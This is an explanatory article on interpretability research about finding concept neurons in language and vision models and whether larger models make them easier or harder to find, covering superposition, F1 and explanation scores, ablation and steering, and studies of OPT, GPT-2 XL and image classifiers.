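# Finding concept neurons in language models of different sizes

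## What a concept neuron is and what counts as finding one

A concept neuron is a single unit inside a language model that responds to an abstract property of text, such as being written in French or being source code in the programming language Go, across many different words. Large models have hundreds of thousands of units or more, and most of them have no meaning that a person can easily state. Looking for the ones that do is part of interpretability research, the study of the computations inside a trained model. Researchers have reported concept neurons in networks of very different sizes, and they disagree about whether such neurons are easier or harder to find in larger models. They disagree partly about the networks themselves and partly about what counts as finding a concept neuron, since a neuron can pass one reasonable test and fail another.

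### Neurons in a transformer

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), transforms the vectors through a stack of layers and predicts the next token. In a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector called the residual stream.

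The neurons sit in the middle of the MLP. Let $h$ be the residual-stream vector at one token. Following the set-up of Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, the activation of neuron $j$ at that token is

$$a_j = \sigma\big(w_j \cdot \gamma(h) + b_j\big)$$

Here $\gamma$ rescales the vector, $w_j$ holds the neuron's input weights, $b_j$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinearity, a fixed curve that lets large positive numbers through and flattens negative ones to roughly zero. Together, $w_j$ and $b_j$ determine when the neuron fires, and its activation is high when $h$ points in the same direction as $w_j$. For every neuron in the layer, the MLP then adds $a_j v_j$ to the residual stream, where the output weights $v_j$ determine what the neuron contributes when it fires. Newer models such as Llama 3 use a gated MLP, which multiplies the output of the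 nonlinearity by a second weighted sum. In those models, the neuron's activation is this product, read just before the output weights apply.

In most parts of a network, there is no reason to expect a single coordinate of a vector to mean anything. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with word embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a model's input. Someone could mix all the coordinates with an invertible linear map and undo the mixing in the next set of weights. The model would behave identically, but each coordinate would now hold a different quantity.

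The nonlinearity blocks this trick because it acts on each coordinate separately. For example, a nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero turns the vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we rotate the vector counterclockwise by 45 degrees, apply the same nonlinearity, and rotate back, we get (1, −1), so the result depends on the choice of axes. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis. A layer needs one before it makes sense to ask what a single neuron means. A privileged basis also encourages features to line up with single neurons during training, but Elhage and colleagues stress that features often don't.

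### "return", but only in Go

The boundary between a concept neuron and a token-level neuron, which responds to a particular token or short sequence of tokens, can be hard to draw. For example, Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on "return", a keyword in many programming languages, only when the surrounding text is Go code. The neuron is in the one-billion-parameter model of Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes.

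That fact alone doesn't settle the question, because a neuron that fired only on Go's "return" would still be a token-level neuron with a narrow condition. Two comparisons are needed: the same word across different languages, to test whether the neuron depends on more than the word, and different words within Go, to test whether it responds to Go code in general. Gurnee and colleagues recorded the activation on every token, inside and outside Go, and on that evidence the neuron tracks the language. It is therefore a concept neuron, and "return" is the token on which its dependence on context is easy to see.

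Even so, the concept a neuron responds to may not match the way a person would define it. Many of the code neurons in the same work stop firing inside code comments, and the French neuron also fires on French names in English text.

### Several features in one neuron

In this literature, a feature is a property of the input that most people would recognise. A monosemantic neuron responds to one feature, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. A neuron's selectivity is the degree to which it responds to only one feature. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of polysemanticity, which requires that a neuron fire strongly for two distinct concepts and that changing its activation alter the model's behaviour on both.

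The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons, A and B, and represents three features with them. French text sets the pair to (1, 0), Go code sets it to (0, 1), and legal text sets it to (0.7, 0.7). Neuron A then fires for French and legal text, and B fires for Go code and legal text. Either neuron is puzzling on its own, but later layers can separate the three cases because their patterns differ. Features can be confused when they occur together. For example, a Go file full of French comments gives (1, 1), which looks like a strong signal for legal text. If the features are rare enough, this happens rarely, and the benefit of representing more features outweighs the occasional confusion.

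Elhage and colleagues found that small networks learn this arrangement during training. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

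Something similar seems to happen in real models. In the early layers of Pythia, Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect two-word phrases such as "social security", and found many that distinguished the phrase almost perfectly from its component words. Each of those neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. Adding the activations of three of them isolated "social security" almost completely, because few other phrases activated all three. A neuron's top-activating examples, the passages on which its activation is highest, can mislead researchers, who often use them to interpret it. For one such neuron in the smallest model, 16 of the top 20 examples across ten billion tokens of training text were German words beginning "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those examples would conclude that the neuron detects German words and miss nearly everything else it responds to.

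Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that finding polysemantic neurons doesn't establish it, citing work by Lecomte and others in which they arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known concept neuron comes from a recurrent network rather than a transformer. A recurrent network reads text in order and carries a summary of it forward as a fixed number of values. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained one with a single layer of 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews. It was trained only to predict the next byte, which is roughly one character. The reviews were not labelled as favourable or unfavourable.

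The researchers then trained a linear classifier on labelled reviews, using the 4,096 unit values at the end of each review as inputs. They penalised the classifier for the total size of its weights, which pushes the weights of unhelpful inputs to zero. According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the team noticed that the classifier used surprisingly few units, and then found one that was highly predictive by itself. On IMDB film reviews, this unit's values formed two well-separated clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A cut-off on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of the reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units together.

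Radford and colleagues also generated new reviews while holding the unit's value fixed at +1 or −1. The network produced praise at +1 ("Best hammock ever!") and complaints at −1. The complaints included an occasional favourable sentence, which the team thought might reflect a training set with over five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

The small gap between 92.30 and 92.88 shows that the unit was enough for good classification, but not that it held almost everything the network retained about sentiment, as they inferred. Plenty of other units held the same information. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) removed the unit from the classifier's inputs and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.28 to 91.77 per cent, and on a set of short film-review sentences it rose slightly, from 91.76 to 91.87. They also trained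 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units, and most of these beat the sentiment unit alone. But they left the network itself intact, so their deletion doesn't bear on the clamping result, which is better evidence that the unit had an effect in the network.

This finding may not carry over well to transformers. The model was trained only on reviews, where sentiment is about the most useful thing to know, and Radford and colleagues suspected that their recurrent design, which gates each unit separately, encourages features to line up with single units. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes sentiment in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI transformer, as a direction in the residual stream that various specialised neurons write to. One neuron fires on "however" after something negative, and another fires on negative words after a contraction such as "don't".

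### Four measures of findability

Findability here means how easily a search finds concept neurons. Researchers have measured it in at least four ways: the number of concept neurons in a model, their share of all neurons, the highest F1 score of any single neuron for a given concept, and the explanation score.

F1 combines two error rates. Treat the neuron as a detector that fires or stays quiet on each token. Let $TP$ be the tokens on which it fires and the concept is present, $FP$ those on which it fires and the concept is absent, and $FN$ those on which it stays quiet although the concept is present. Then

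$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Precision is the fraction of a neuron's firings that are correct, and recall is the fraction of the concept's occurrences on which it fires. Both are measured on labelled text, and precision depends heavily on how common the concept is in that text. Suppose a concept occurs on 100 of 10,000 tokens, and a neuron fires on 90 of those and on 90 others. Recall is 0.9, precision is 0.5, and F1 is about 0.64. Now suppose the same neuron is tested on 100 tokens with the concept and 100 without. It fires on under 1 per cent of tokens that lack the concept, so we would expect about one false alarm. Recall would still be 0.9, but precision would rise to 0.99 and F1 to about 0.94.

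Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron with an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but when they counted its firings in the raw text, less than half were on titles. The rest were on section headings, so the neuron responded to a coherent category that was broader than its label. Low precision with high recall often has this cause, although a polysemantic neuron produces the same pattern. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron is narrower than the concept being tested.

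The explanation score needs no labels. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes a short description of what makes a neuron fire. A language model then uses the description to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. A low score can therefore result from an incoherent neuron, a poor description or a poor prediction. A description can also score highly even when it is too broad. EleutherAI, a research group, gives the example of a unit that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Predictions based on the description "the word stop" can still correlate well with that unit's real activations.

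These measures can move in opposite directions as a model grows. In the invented figures below, each concept neuron in both models has an explanation score of 0.6, and every other neuron has a score of 0.1.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Number of concept neurons | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| Share of all neurons | 20% | 8% |
| Best single-neuron F1 for French text | 0.80 | 0.95 |
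| Mean explanation score | 0.20 | 0.14 |

The larger model has four times as many concept neurons and a better French detector, but concept neurons make up a smaller share of its neurons. Its mean explanation score is lower because of this change in proportions, since neither kind of neuron has become harder to explain. The larger model would therefore look worse to someone who samples neurons at random, even though a search for a French detector would show an improvement.

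A kind of neuron can become more numerous in larger models while making up a smaller share of all neurons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) reports this for neurons whose activations closely match those of a neuron in an independently trained model. These neurons were also more selective in larger models. The number of concept neurons and the best F1 for a concept can also move in opposite directions. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model may replace one neuron for capitalised words with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. That would raise the number of concept neurons but lower the best F1 for "capitalised".

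### What a neuron responds to and what it does

All four measures concern the input side. A neuron could respond perfectly to French text while its output weights contributed almost nothing to the model's predictions. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) uses an observational test to check whether a neuron fires on all the texts an explanation covers and no others, and an intervention test to check whether the neuron carries the concept's influence on the model's behaviour. Among GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL, even the most confident had high error rates on the observational test and showed little causal effect on the intervention test.

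A neuron's output weights give a clue to its role, and checking them takes little compute. Multiplying them by the model's final matrix, which turns the residual stream into a score for every possible next token, gives the neuron's direct effect on each score. Gurnee and colleagues did this for neurons that fire on punctuation at the end of a sentence. The neurons raised the scores of most capitalised tokens and lowered those of most lowercase ones. "amazon" and "wordpress" were among the lowercase exceptions, presumably because a full stop also comes before such words in web addresses. This calculation leaves out the neuron's effects through later layers. To measure those, a researcher has to change the neuron's activation and run the model again.

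The bluntest way to do so is ablation, which means replacing the neuron's activation with zero, or with its average over a body of text, and comparing the output before and after. Using zero is simpler, but it can push the network into a state that ordinary text never produces. When Gurnee and colleagues set single French neurons to zero, the models' prediction error rose on French text and barely changed on other text, which is good evidence that the neurons matter for French in particular. The error on French text rose by 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. This smaller effect does not prove that the larger model's French neuron is less selective, because that model has over forty times as many neurons and some of the others may well do the same job.

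Ablating a few neurons at once can have a much larger effect. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports an experiment that zeroed the highest-ranked neurons in every layer and measured how strongly the residual stream pointed along a direction for a given emotion. Zeroing the first two to four neurons per layer caused most of the drop, and zeroing up to 128 added little. Because this measure is internal to the model, it is weaker evidence of how ablation would change the text the model writes.

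Steering is a graded version of ablation in which the researcher multiplies the neuron's original activation by $\alpha$, so $\alpha = 1$ changes nothing and $\alpha = 0$ is ablation. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) steered one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B on 50 questions of the form "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" On more than half of the questions, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. The neuron's automatic description was the word "is" in references to state capitals. A reader would hardly guess from this description of where the neuron fires that it helps the model get from a state to its capital.

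There are three views on how a model's size affects how easy it is to find concept neurons. The first is that larger models contain clearer concept neurons, because their extra capacity allows a concept to have its own neuron when it would have to share one in a smaller model. The second is that neurons become harder to explain as models grow. The third is that much of the apparent difference comes from the search method, because a weak method makes readable neurons look unreadable.

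## The view that concepts become clearer as models grow

The view that larger models have clearer concepts comes in large part from a curve that Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, drew for a talk in about 2017. Evan Hubinger described it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019) after long exchanges with Olah, who called the description "pretty accurate".

The curve plots how interpretable a model is against how strong it is. It starts high because very simple models are easy to understand. In a linear regression, for example, each coefficient gives the effect of one input. The curve then drops because slightly stronger models lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and rely on confused substitutes. A weak image classifier might recognise dogs from a mixture of fur texture, dark round spots and grass, and a unit that responds to such a mixture is hard to describe.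 With more capacity, a model can form the concept itself, and the curve climbs until the model performs at about human level. Beyond that point, Olah expected the curve to fall again as models move to concepts that are still crisp but alien to people.

In the comments on Hubinger's post, a reader asked where AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays Go at a superhuman level, would sit on the curve. Olah could only speculate, but he expected it to have abstractions that human players lack, and hoped that people could still learn them with effort. On that view, understanding takes more and more work as the curve finally falls, but remains possible.

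### From handwritten digits to InceptionV1

Olah listed the observations behind the curve, all from image classifiers, in a later forum discussion, *Is the “Valley of Confused Abstractions” real?* On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a model with no hidden layer is easy to understand and a model with one hidden layer is very hard to understand. Large convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, are perhaps slightly easier, both on MNIST and on the small photographs of the CIFAR datasets. AlexNet, trained on the much larger ImageNet dataset, has quite a few interpretable neurons, and InceptionV1 seemed clearer still. Olah warned that these were qualitative impressions and that the curve was a vague intuition that might not be true.

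These examples are weak evidence about the effect of size. Olah found InceptionV1 clearer than AlexNet, though it has only about 7 million parameters and AlexNet has about 60 million. InceptionV1 is also the better classifier, so the comparison fits a curve of clarity against model strength, but it doesn't support the idea that adding neurons makes them clearer. The data also change along the sequence, from ten digits to a thousand kinds of object.

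Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post, doubted that the image classifiers are much evidence for this view. Their concepts look close to human ones, but it is hard to be confident of that without knowing how a network constructs them. Filan also pointed out that a system can use easily understood concepts that are hard to recover from its parts, much as neuroscientists struggle to work out a person's concepts from the brain's wiring. This second objection matters more for finding concept neurons, because a large model could have a clear concept of legal text but spread it over hundreds of neurons, and a search for single neurons would miss it.

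### Olah's explanations and what they imply for language

Olah offered six explanations for the trend and suspected that several were at work. They lead to quite different expectations about language models.

The curve was originally based on the idea that small models have limited capacity. The post that prompted the discussion suggests that GPT-2 might be too small to have a single concept for "cheese" and "fromage", while a larger model would have one. If this is right, the mistakes of a small model's neurons should follow a pattern. Its best French neuron might actually respond to accented letters and a few common words, and so miss French sentences that contain neither. A more capable model's French neuron should detect those sentences.

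The overfitting explanation attributes clear features to the training data. A network that memorises quirks of its training examples develops features that mean little to people, and ImageNet may be too hard for a network to do well on by memorising. If this is right, more varied text should make a language model's neurons clearer, while a larger model trained on the same text should have neurons that are no clearer and might be less clear. *Understanding RL Vision* similarly proposes that game-playing agents' features should become more interpretable as the game levels they train on become more diverse. As evidence, it compares the agents' interpretability with how well they generalise.

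Under superposition, whether neurons become clearer as models grow depends on how fast the number of features grows. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons and represents 5,000 features, or five per neuron. If a layer ten times as wide represents 20,000 features, there are only two per neuron, and the neurons should be easier to read. If it represents 100,000, there are ten per neuron, and they should be harder to read. Olah considers superposition the main factor in language models, because language features tend to be much sparser than visual ones, and sparse features can use the same neurons with little interference. The added neurons in a larger language model might therefore represent new rare features instead of separating the old ones. They could also do some of each, which would fit the finding by Dravid and colleagues that shared neurons become more selective but make up a smaller fraction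 of all neurons.

These causes could also reinforce one another. A feature that recognises a single memorised passage is very rarely active, so it is ideal for superposition. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) explored this possibility because earlier toy networks had unlimited data and could not overfit. If memorised passages clutter the neurons, removing duplicates from the training text should make the neurons clearer without a larger model. Olah also suggested that using crude rules in place of concepts might increase superposition, since a model that needs five rules for one concept has more features to represent. Extra capacity would then let the model replace those rules with the concept and free the neurons they occupied.

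The remaining possibility is that the whole trend is specific to vision, or to the models Olah studied, in which case we can't use it to predict anything about language models.

Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, leans towards this last explanation. In the exchange that opens the discussion, Nanda observes that tiny image models are very hard to interpret, while one-layer transformers are fairly easy, and easier than large ones. A commenter suggests that this is because text arrives as discrete tokens, which suit clean algorithms, whereas an image model has to use many of its parameters to turn pixels into anything meaningful.

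The post's author replied that one-layer transformers could be the readable simple models at the left of the curve, with today's large models still in the dip. That is possible, but it makes the curve very hard to refute, because any model that is hard to understand can be placed in the dip. Another commenter proposed plotting the total amount of a model's ability that people can explain. A one-layer transformer is readable partly because it does so little, and people might understand more in a larger model even if they understand a smaller fraction of it. Nanda's comparison is between whole models, so individual neurons could still be clearer in the larger ones.

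### Spare neurons in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) make the best argument from language models in *Neurons in Large Language Models*. They studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta, at sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT's nonlinearity replaces every negative number with zero, so each neuron is either on or off at a given token. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of varied text, including encyclopedia articles, code, mathematics and legal documents, and looked for neurons that never turned on.

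In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70 per cent of neurons never fired on any of the text tested. Larger models had more of these inactive neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often. But the inactive neurons were all in the first half of the network.

Voita and colleagues explain this by the ratio of concepts to neurons. Early layers mostly deal with shallow patterns such as particular words, and the number of these patterns is limited. A wider layer can give some patterns neurons of their own and still have neurons left over.

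To test this, they looked for token detectors, neurons that respond almost exclusively to a set of one to five tokens. A neuron qualified if it fired at least 95 per cent of the time that each of its tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95 per cent of its firings. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, more than the smaller models had. Most responded to variants of one word, such as "school", "Schools" and "schooling". No layer had detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but the whole model had them for over 10,000 because different layers largely covered different words. The number of three-token sequences with their own detectors jumped at 30 billion parameters.

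This is good evidence that larger models have more neurons dedicated to single features, at least when those features are tokens. Even in the largest OPT model, which has 64 layers of 36,864 neurons, token detectors make up only about 0.2 per cent of the total. Token detectors, such as a neuron for "school", are also not concept neurons.

The argument is much weaker for abstract concepts, as Voita and colleagues recognise. They expect later layers to handle meaning, where possible fine-grained concepts far outnumber neurons, so a model can reserve neurons for only a few of them. The 66-billion-parameter model fits this, since it has no inactive neurons in its second half, where abstract concepts are most likely to be. There is therefore little reason to think that its size has reduced how much these concepts share neurons.

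It is also unclear why these neurons are inactive. They might respond to patterns too rare to appear in 20 million tokens. Voita and colleagues say this would support their account, since even very rare patterns would then have their own neurons. But neurons can also become inactive during training. Once a neuron with this kind of nonlinearity outputs zero on every input, it receives no learning signal and may never recover, whether or not the layer has neurons to spare.

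Two further results complicate the trend. First, some very readable neurons disappear in larger models. The second layer of the 125-million-parameter model has ten neurons that each fire only at certain positions in the text, in a repeating pattern, regardless of the words. Together they cover every position. Models in this family with 6.7 billion parameters or more have no such neurons. Second, the 350-million-parameter model has no inactive neurons and none of the sparse firing seen in the family's other models. It rescales its vectors after the attention and MLP parts of each layer instead of before, and Voita and colleagues think this small design difference is responsible.

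### Human tests on vision models

The claim about vision is easier to test, because people can quickly judge what a set of images has in common. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) began with the hypothesis that scale would make models easier to interpret. Larger models might need less superposition, and models with more training data make decisions more like people's, which could mean that they use features people recognise.

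In each trial, a participant saw the nine images that activated a unit most strongly and the nine that activated it least. The participant then picked which of two new images activated it more, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and their training sets ranged from one million to 400 million images. The team collected over 130,000 responses on 767 randomly chosen units, and 76,000 passed its quality checks.

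Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time for every model, and most differences between models were not statistically significant. The newer designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. The researchers designed the study to detect differences of ten percentage points or more, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. The models also covered only a thirteenfold range of sizes, compared with a roughly five-hundredfold range in OPT.

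Even the 80 per cent accuracy depended partly on the choice of test images. For two of the models, the researchers replaced the most extreme test images with images from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, and accuracy fell sharply. People had learned what activates a unit most strongly, but this helped them much less in predicting its ordinary behaviour. Zimmermann and colleagues concluded that developers would have to design models to be interpretable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that in language models designed this way, all four of its interpretability measures improved as training compute grew. However, these models differ from ordinary transformers, where concept neurons emerge without being designed in.

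Human trials are too expensive for large surveys, so *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with a program that measures how similar images look. Its scores correlated at 0.98 with the human averages for models and at 0.80 with the human scores for single units. The program scored more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. GoogLeNet scored highest, and better ImageNet classifiers tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. The best units scored about equally well in every model, so most of the difference between models came from their worst units.

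This is hard to reconcile with a curve on which concepts become clearer as models get stronger. When the team followed a network through training, its scores also peaked after the first pass through the data, then declined as accuracy improved. The team suspects that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes and later replaces them with more complex ones. But wider layers did score higher, as the superposition explanation predicts. The team cautions that width may be correlated with other factors, such as depth, but suggests that widening a model's layers could make it more interpretable, while adding layers would not.

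Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in the two-choice task. They replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Participants should then have scored 50 per cent, but they scored 60.0 per cent for the model ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for the vision transformer ViT-B/32, presumably by ruling out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and ViT-B/32 scored 80 per cent, but measured from these baselines, ViT-B/32 is ahead by 27 points to 23. The finding that scale makes no difference therefore relies on scores that are not quite comparable between models. The automated version probably has the same problem, because it also compares each test image with both sets of examples.

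Colin and colleagues then ran a new experiment in which participants, instead of choosing between two images, clicked on the part of an image where they expected a feature to be active or described the feature in words. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which are added networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a larger set of rarely active features, so the results do not concern single neurons. Of the six vision transformers tested, only a small and a medium model, both trained on labelled images, differed in size but shared a training method. The medium model scored 86 on the clicking task and the small one scored 80.3, on a scale where chance is 50. Participants also agreed slightly more about what the medium model's features meant, but their descriptions matched the images equally well for both models. Because they come from one pair of models, these results are only weak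 evidence that concepts become clearer as models grow.

The other four were foundation models, trained on broad data to serve many tasks. They were about as large as the medium model and more accurate on ImageNet, yet they scored between 71 and 79.7 on the clicking task. Colin and colleagues suggest that such models may succeed partly through "superhuman" features, which work well but make little sense to people, much like those at the alien end of Olah's curve. However, interpretability did not correlate significantly with performance on any of their benchmarks. It correlated much more strongly with how tightly a feature's activity was confined to one part of the image. DINOv3, whose training encourages such local features, was among the most capable of the six models and did better than most of the other foundation models on the clicking task.

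## The view that neurons become harder to explain as models grow

Some researchers expect larger language models to be harder to read one neuron at a time because they think useful features outnumber neurons at every model size that is feasible to train. A huge number of properties of text help to predict the next word, from being in French to mentioning a minor character in one series of novels, while even a wide layer has only tens of thousands of neurons. Many neurons would therefore have to represent several features at once. A larger model has more neurons, but on this view it uses them for features that the smaller model left out, so many of its neurons still represent several features each.

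### Would the crowding ever ease?

Elhage and colleagues call polysemanticity inevitable when features outnumber neurons, but most neurons could still be monosemantic. In a layer with 1,000 neurons and 5,000 features, 900 features could each have their own neuron while the other 4,100 share the remaining 100. The argument therefore holds only if this sharing is spread across the layer. Elhage and colleagues found both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in their toy networks.

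In a space of $n$ dimensions, at most $n$ directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. A layer can therefore store far more features than it has neurons. Computing new features takes more neurons than storing them. Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, proved that for tasks such as taking the logical AND of many pairs of inputs, a network with $n$ neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features. The limit on features per neuron therefore grows like $n/\log n$, so going from 6,400 neurons to 12,800 raises it by a factor of about 1.85. This limit allows crowding to get worse with size, though a trained network may stay far below it.

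Other work on toy models suggests that crowding could eventually ease. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a critical width in the toy model that Elhage and colleagues introduced. Below that width, the network represents only some of the features, and extra width lets it represent more. Above it, the network represents every feature, and its error falls in inverse proportion to width. In this model, the claim that added capacity goes to more features therefore holds only below the critical width.

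Nobody knows which side real language models are on, because nobody can count the useful features of text the way an experimenter can set their number in a toy model. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) suggests that real models may be in heavier superposition than earlier theories of scaling assumed, but heavy superposition is possible on either side. The toy results also concern the width of the vector that holds the features, so they are only indirect evidence about MLP neurons.

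Elhage and colleagues themselves used a more hopeful definition, in which a feature is a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. This definition is compatible with widespread mixing today if existing models are far too small.

### Describe, simulate, score

The main evidence that neurons get harder to explain as models grow is an OpenAI study that Bills and colleagues published in May 2023. It examined neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4 served as both the explainer, which writes a description of each neuron, and the simulator, which predicts the neuron's activations from that description.

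*The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how the OpenAI team generated the descriptions. The team ran GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random 64-token excerpts from its training data and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. For each neuron, they gave GPT-4 the five excerpts containing its highest activations, with each token listed beside its activation. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what made the neuron fire. According to *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), the team used top-activating excerpts because they led to better descriptions than random ones.

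As simulator, GPT-4 saw only this description and the test passages. With real activations $a_i$ and predicted activations $\hat a_i$, the explanation score is the correlation over all the tokens of all the passages together:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

Bars mark averages. Suppose the description is "rivers and flooding" and the only test passage is "The Danube floods the old bridge". The activations below are invented.

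| Token | The | Danube | floods | the | old | bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages are 3 and 2. The numerator is 48 and the denominator is about 64, so the score is 0.75. The simulator was right about "river" but missed "bridge". If a better description led it to predict 6 for "bridge", the score would rise to 0.99. Doubling all the predictions would not change the score, because correlation depends on the pattern of highs and lows, not their scale.

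Bills and colleagues also had a stricter score, based on ablation. It replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the subject model's output changes. Atkinson and Feucht give it as

$$\text{score} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=s(x)) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{AvgJSD}\big(m(x, n=\mu) \,\|\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

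Here $m(x)$ is the model's next-token probabilities on text $x$. The numerator replaces the activations of neuron $n$ with the predictions $s(x)$, and the denominator replaces them with the neuron's average activation $\mu$. AvgJSD is the average over tokens of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the predictions shift the output by 0.03 and the average activation shifts it by 0.04, the score is 1 − 0.75, or 0.25. The score is 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they do only as well as the average activation.

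The ablation score is closer to what researchers want to know, since it tests whether a description captures the part of the neuron's behaviour that affects the model's output. It also takes more compute, because the subject model has to be run again with the altered neuron. Bills and colleagues found that correlation was a reasonable proxy and mostly used that. In vision models, *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) later found a quadratic relationship between the two scores, so a weak correlation goes with an ablation score very close to zero. Most of the OpenAI descriptions scored about that low when the team tested them by ablation on random text.

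The team also worried that a description might help the simulator through some hidden code while meaning little to a person. They checked this with human raters, who preferred the descriptions that scored well.

### Results from GPT-2 XL and other sizes

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons, and OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200. The average score was about 0.15, and just over 1,000 neurons (about 0.3 per cent) scored at least 0.8. OpenAI described most of these well-explained neurons as not very interesting, and reported many interesting ones that GPT-4 didn't explain well. Lee and colleagues note that the thousand best were mostly in the early layers. Scores were generally lower in later layers.

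Scores also fell as the subject model grew. Atkinson and Feucht write that they "plummet". This result most directly supports the view that individual neurons are less interpretable in larger models. It is harder to dismiss than the low average score, because a poor method would do about equally badly at every size.

Better explainers improved the scores, but slowly. People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 and were also better simulators. But *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), a later study of the same data, reports that human descriptions also scored poorly. If GPT-4's lack of insight had been the only problem, human descriptions should have scored much higher.

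### Searching for directions instead of neurons

Bills and colleagues then stopped assuming that neurons are the right thing to describe and considered directions in a layer. A direction is a weighted combination of the layer's neurons, with activation $\sum_j u_j a_j$, where $u_j$ is the weight on neuron $j$ and $a_j$ is that neuron's activation. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

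The search started from a random direction. GPT-4 described what the direction responded to and predicted its activations, as it would for a neuron. The team then held the predictions fixed and adjusted the weights $u_j$ to increase the correlation between the predictions and the direction's real activations. This correlation changes smoothly with the weights, so calculus gives the best way to adjust each one. They repeated the cycle, starting with a new description of the adjusted direction.

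In layer 10, the directions reached an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Atkinson and Feucht report that 0.718 is higher than the scores of roughly 98.5 per cent of neurons. The explainer and simulator that failed on ordinary neurons could therefore do well on units in the same layer that were easier to describe. This is strong evidence against the idea that GPT-4 was too weak to describe anything in the network. It suggests that layer 10 contains properties with short descriptions, and that most of these properties don't correspond to single neurons.

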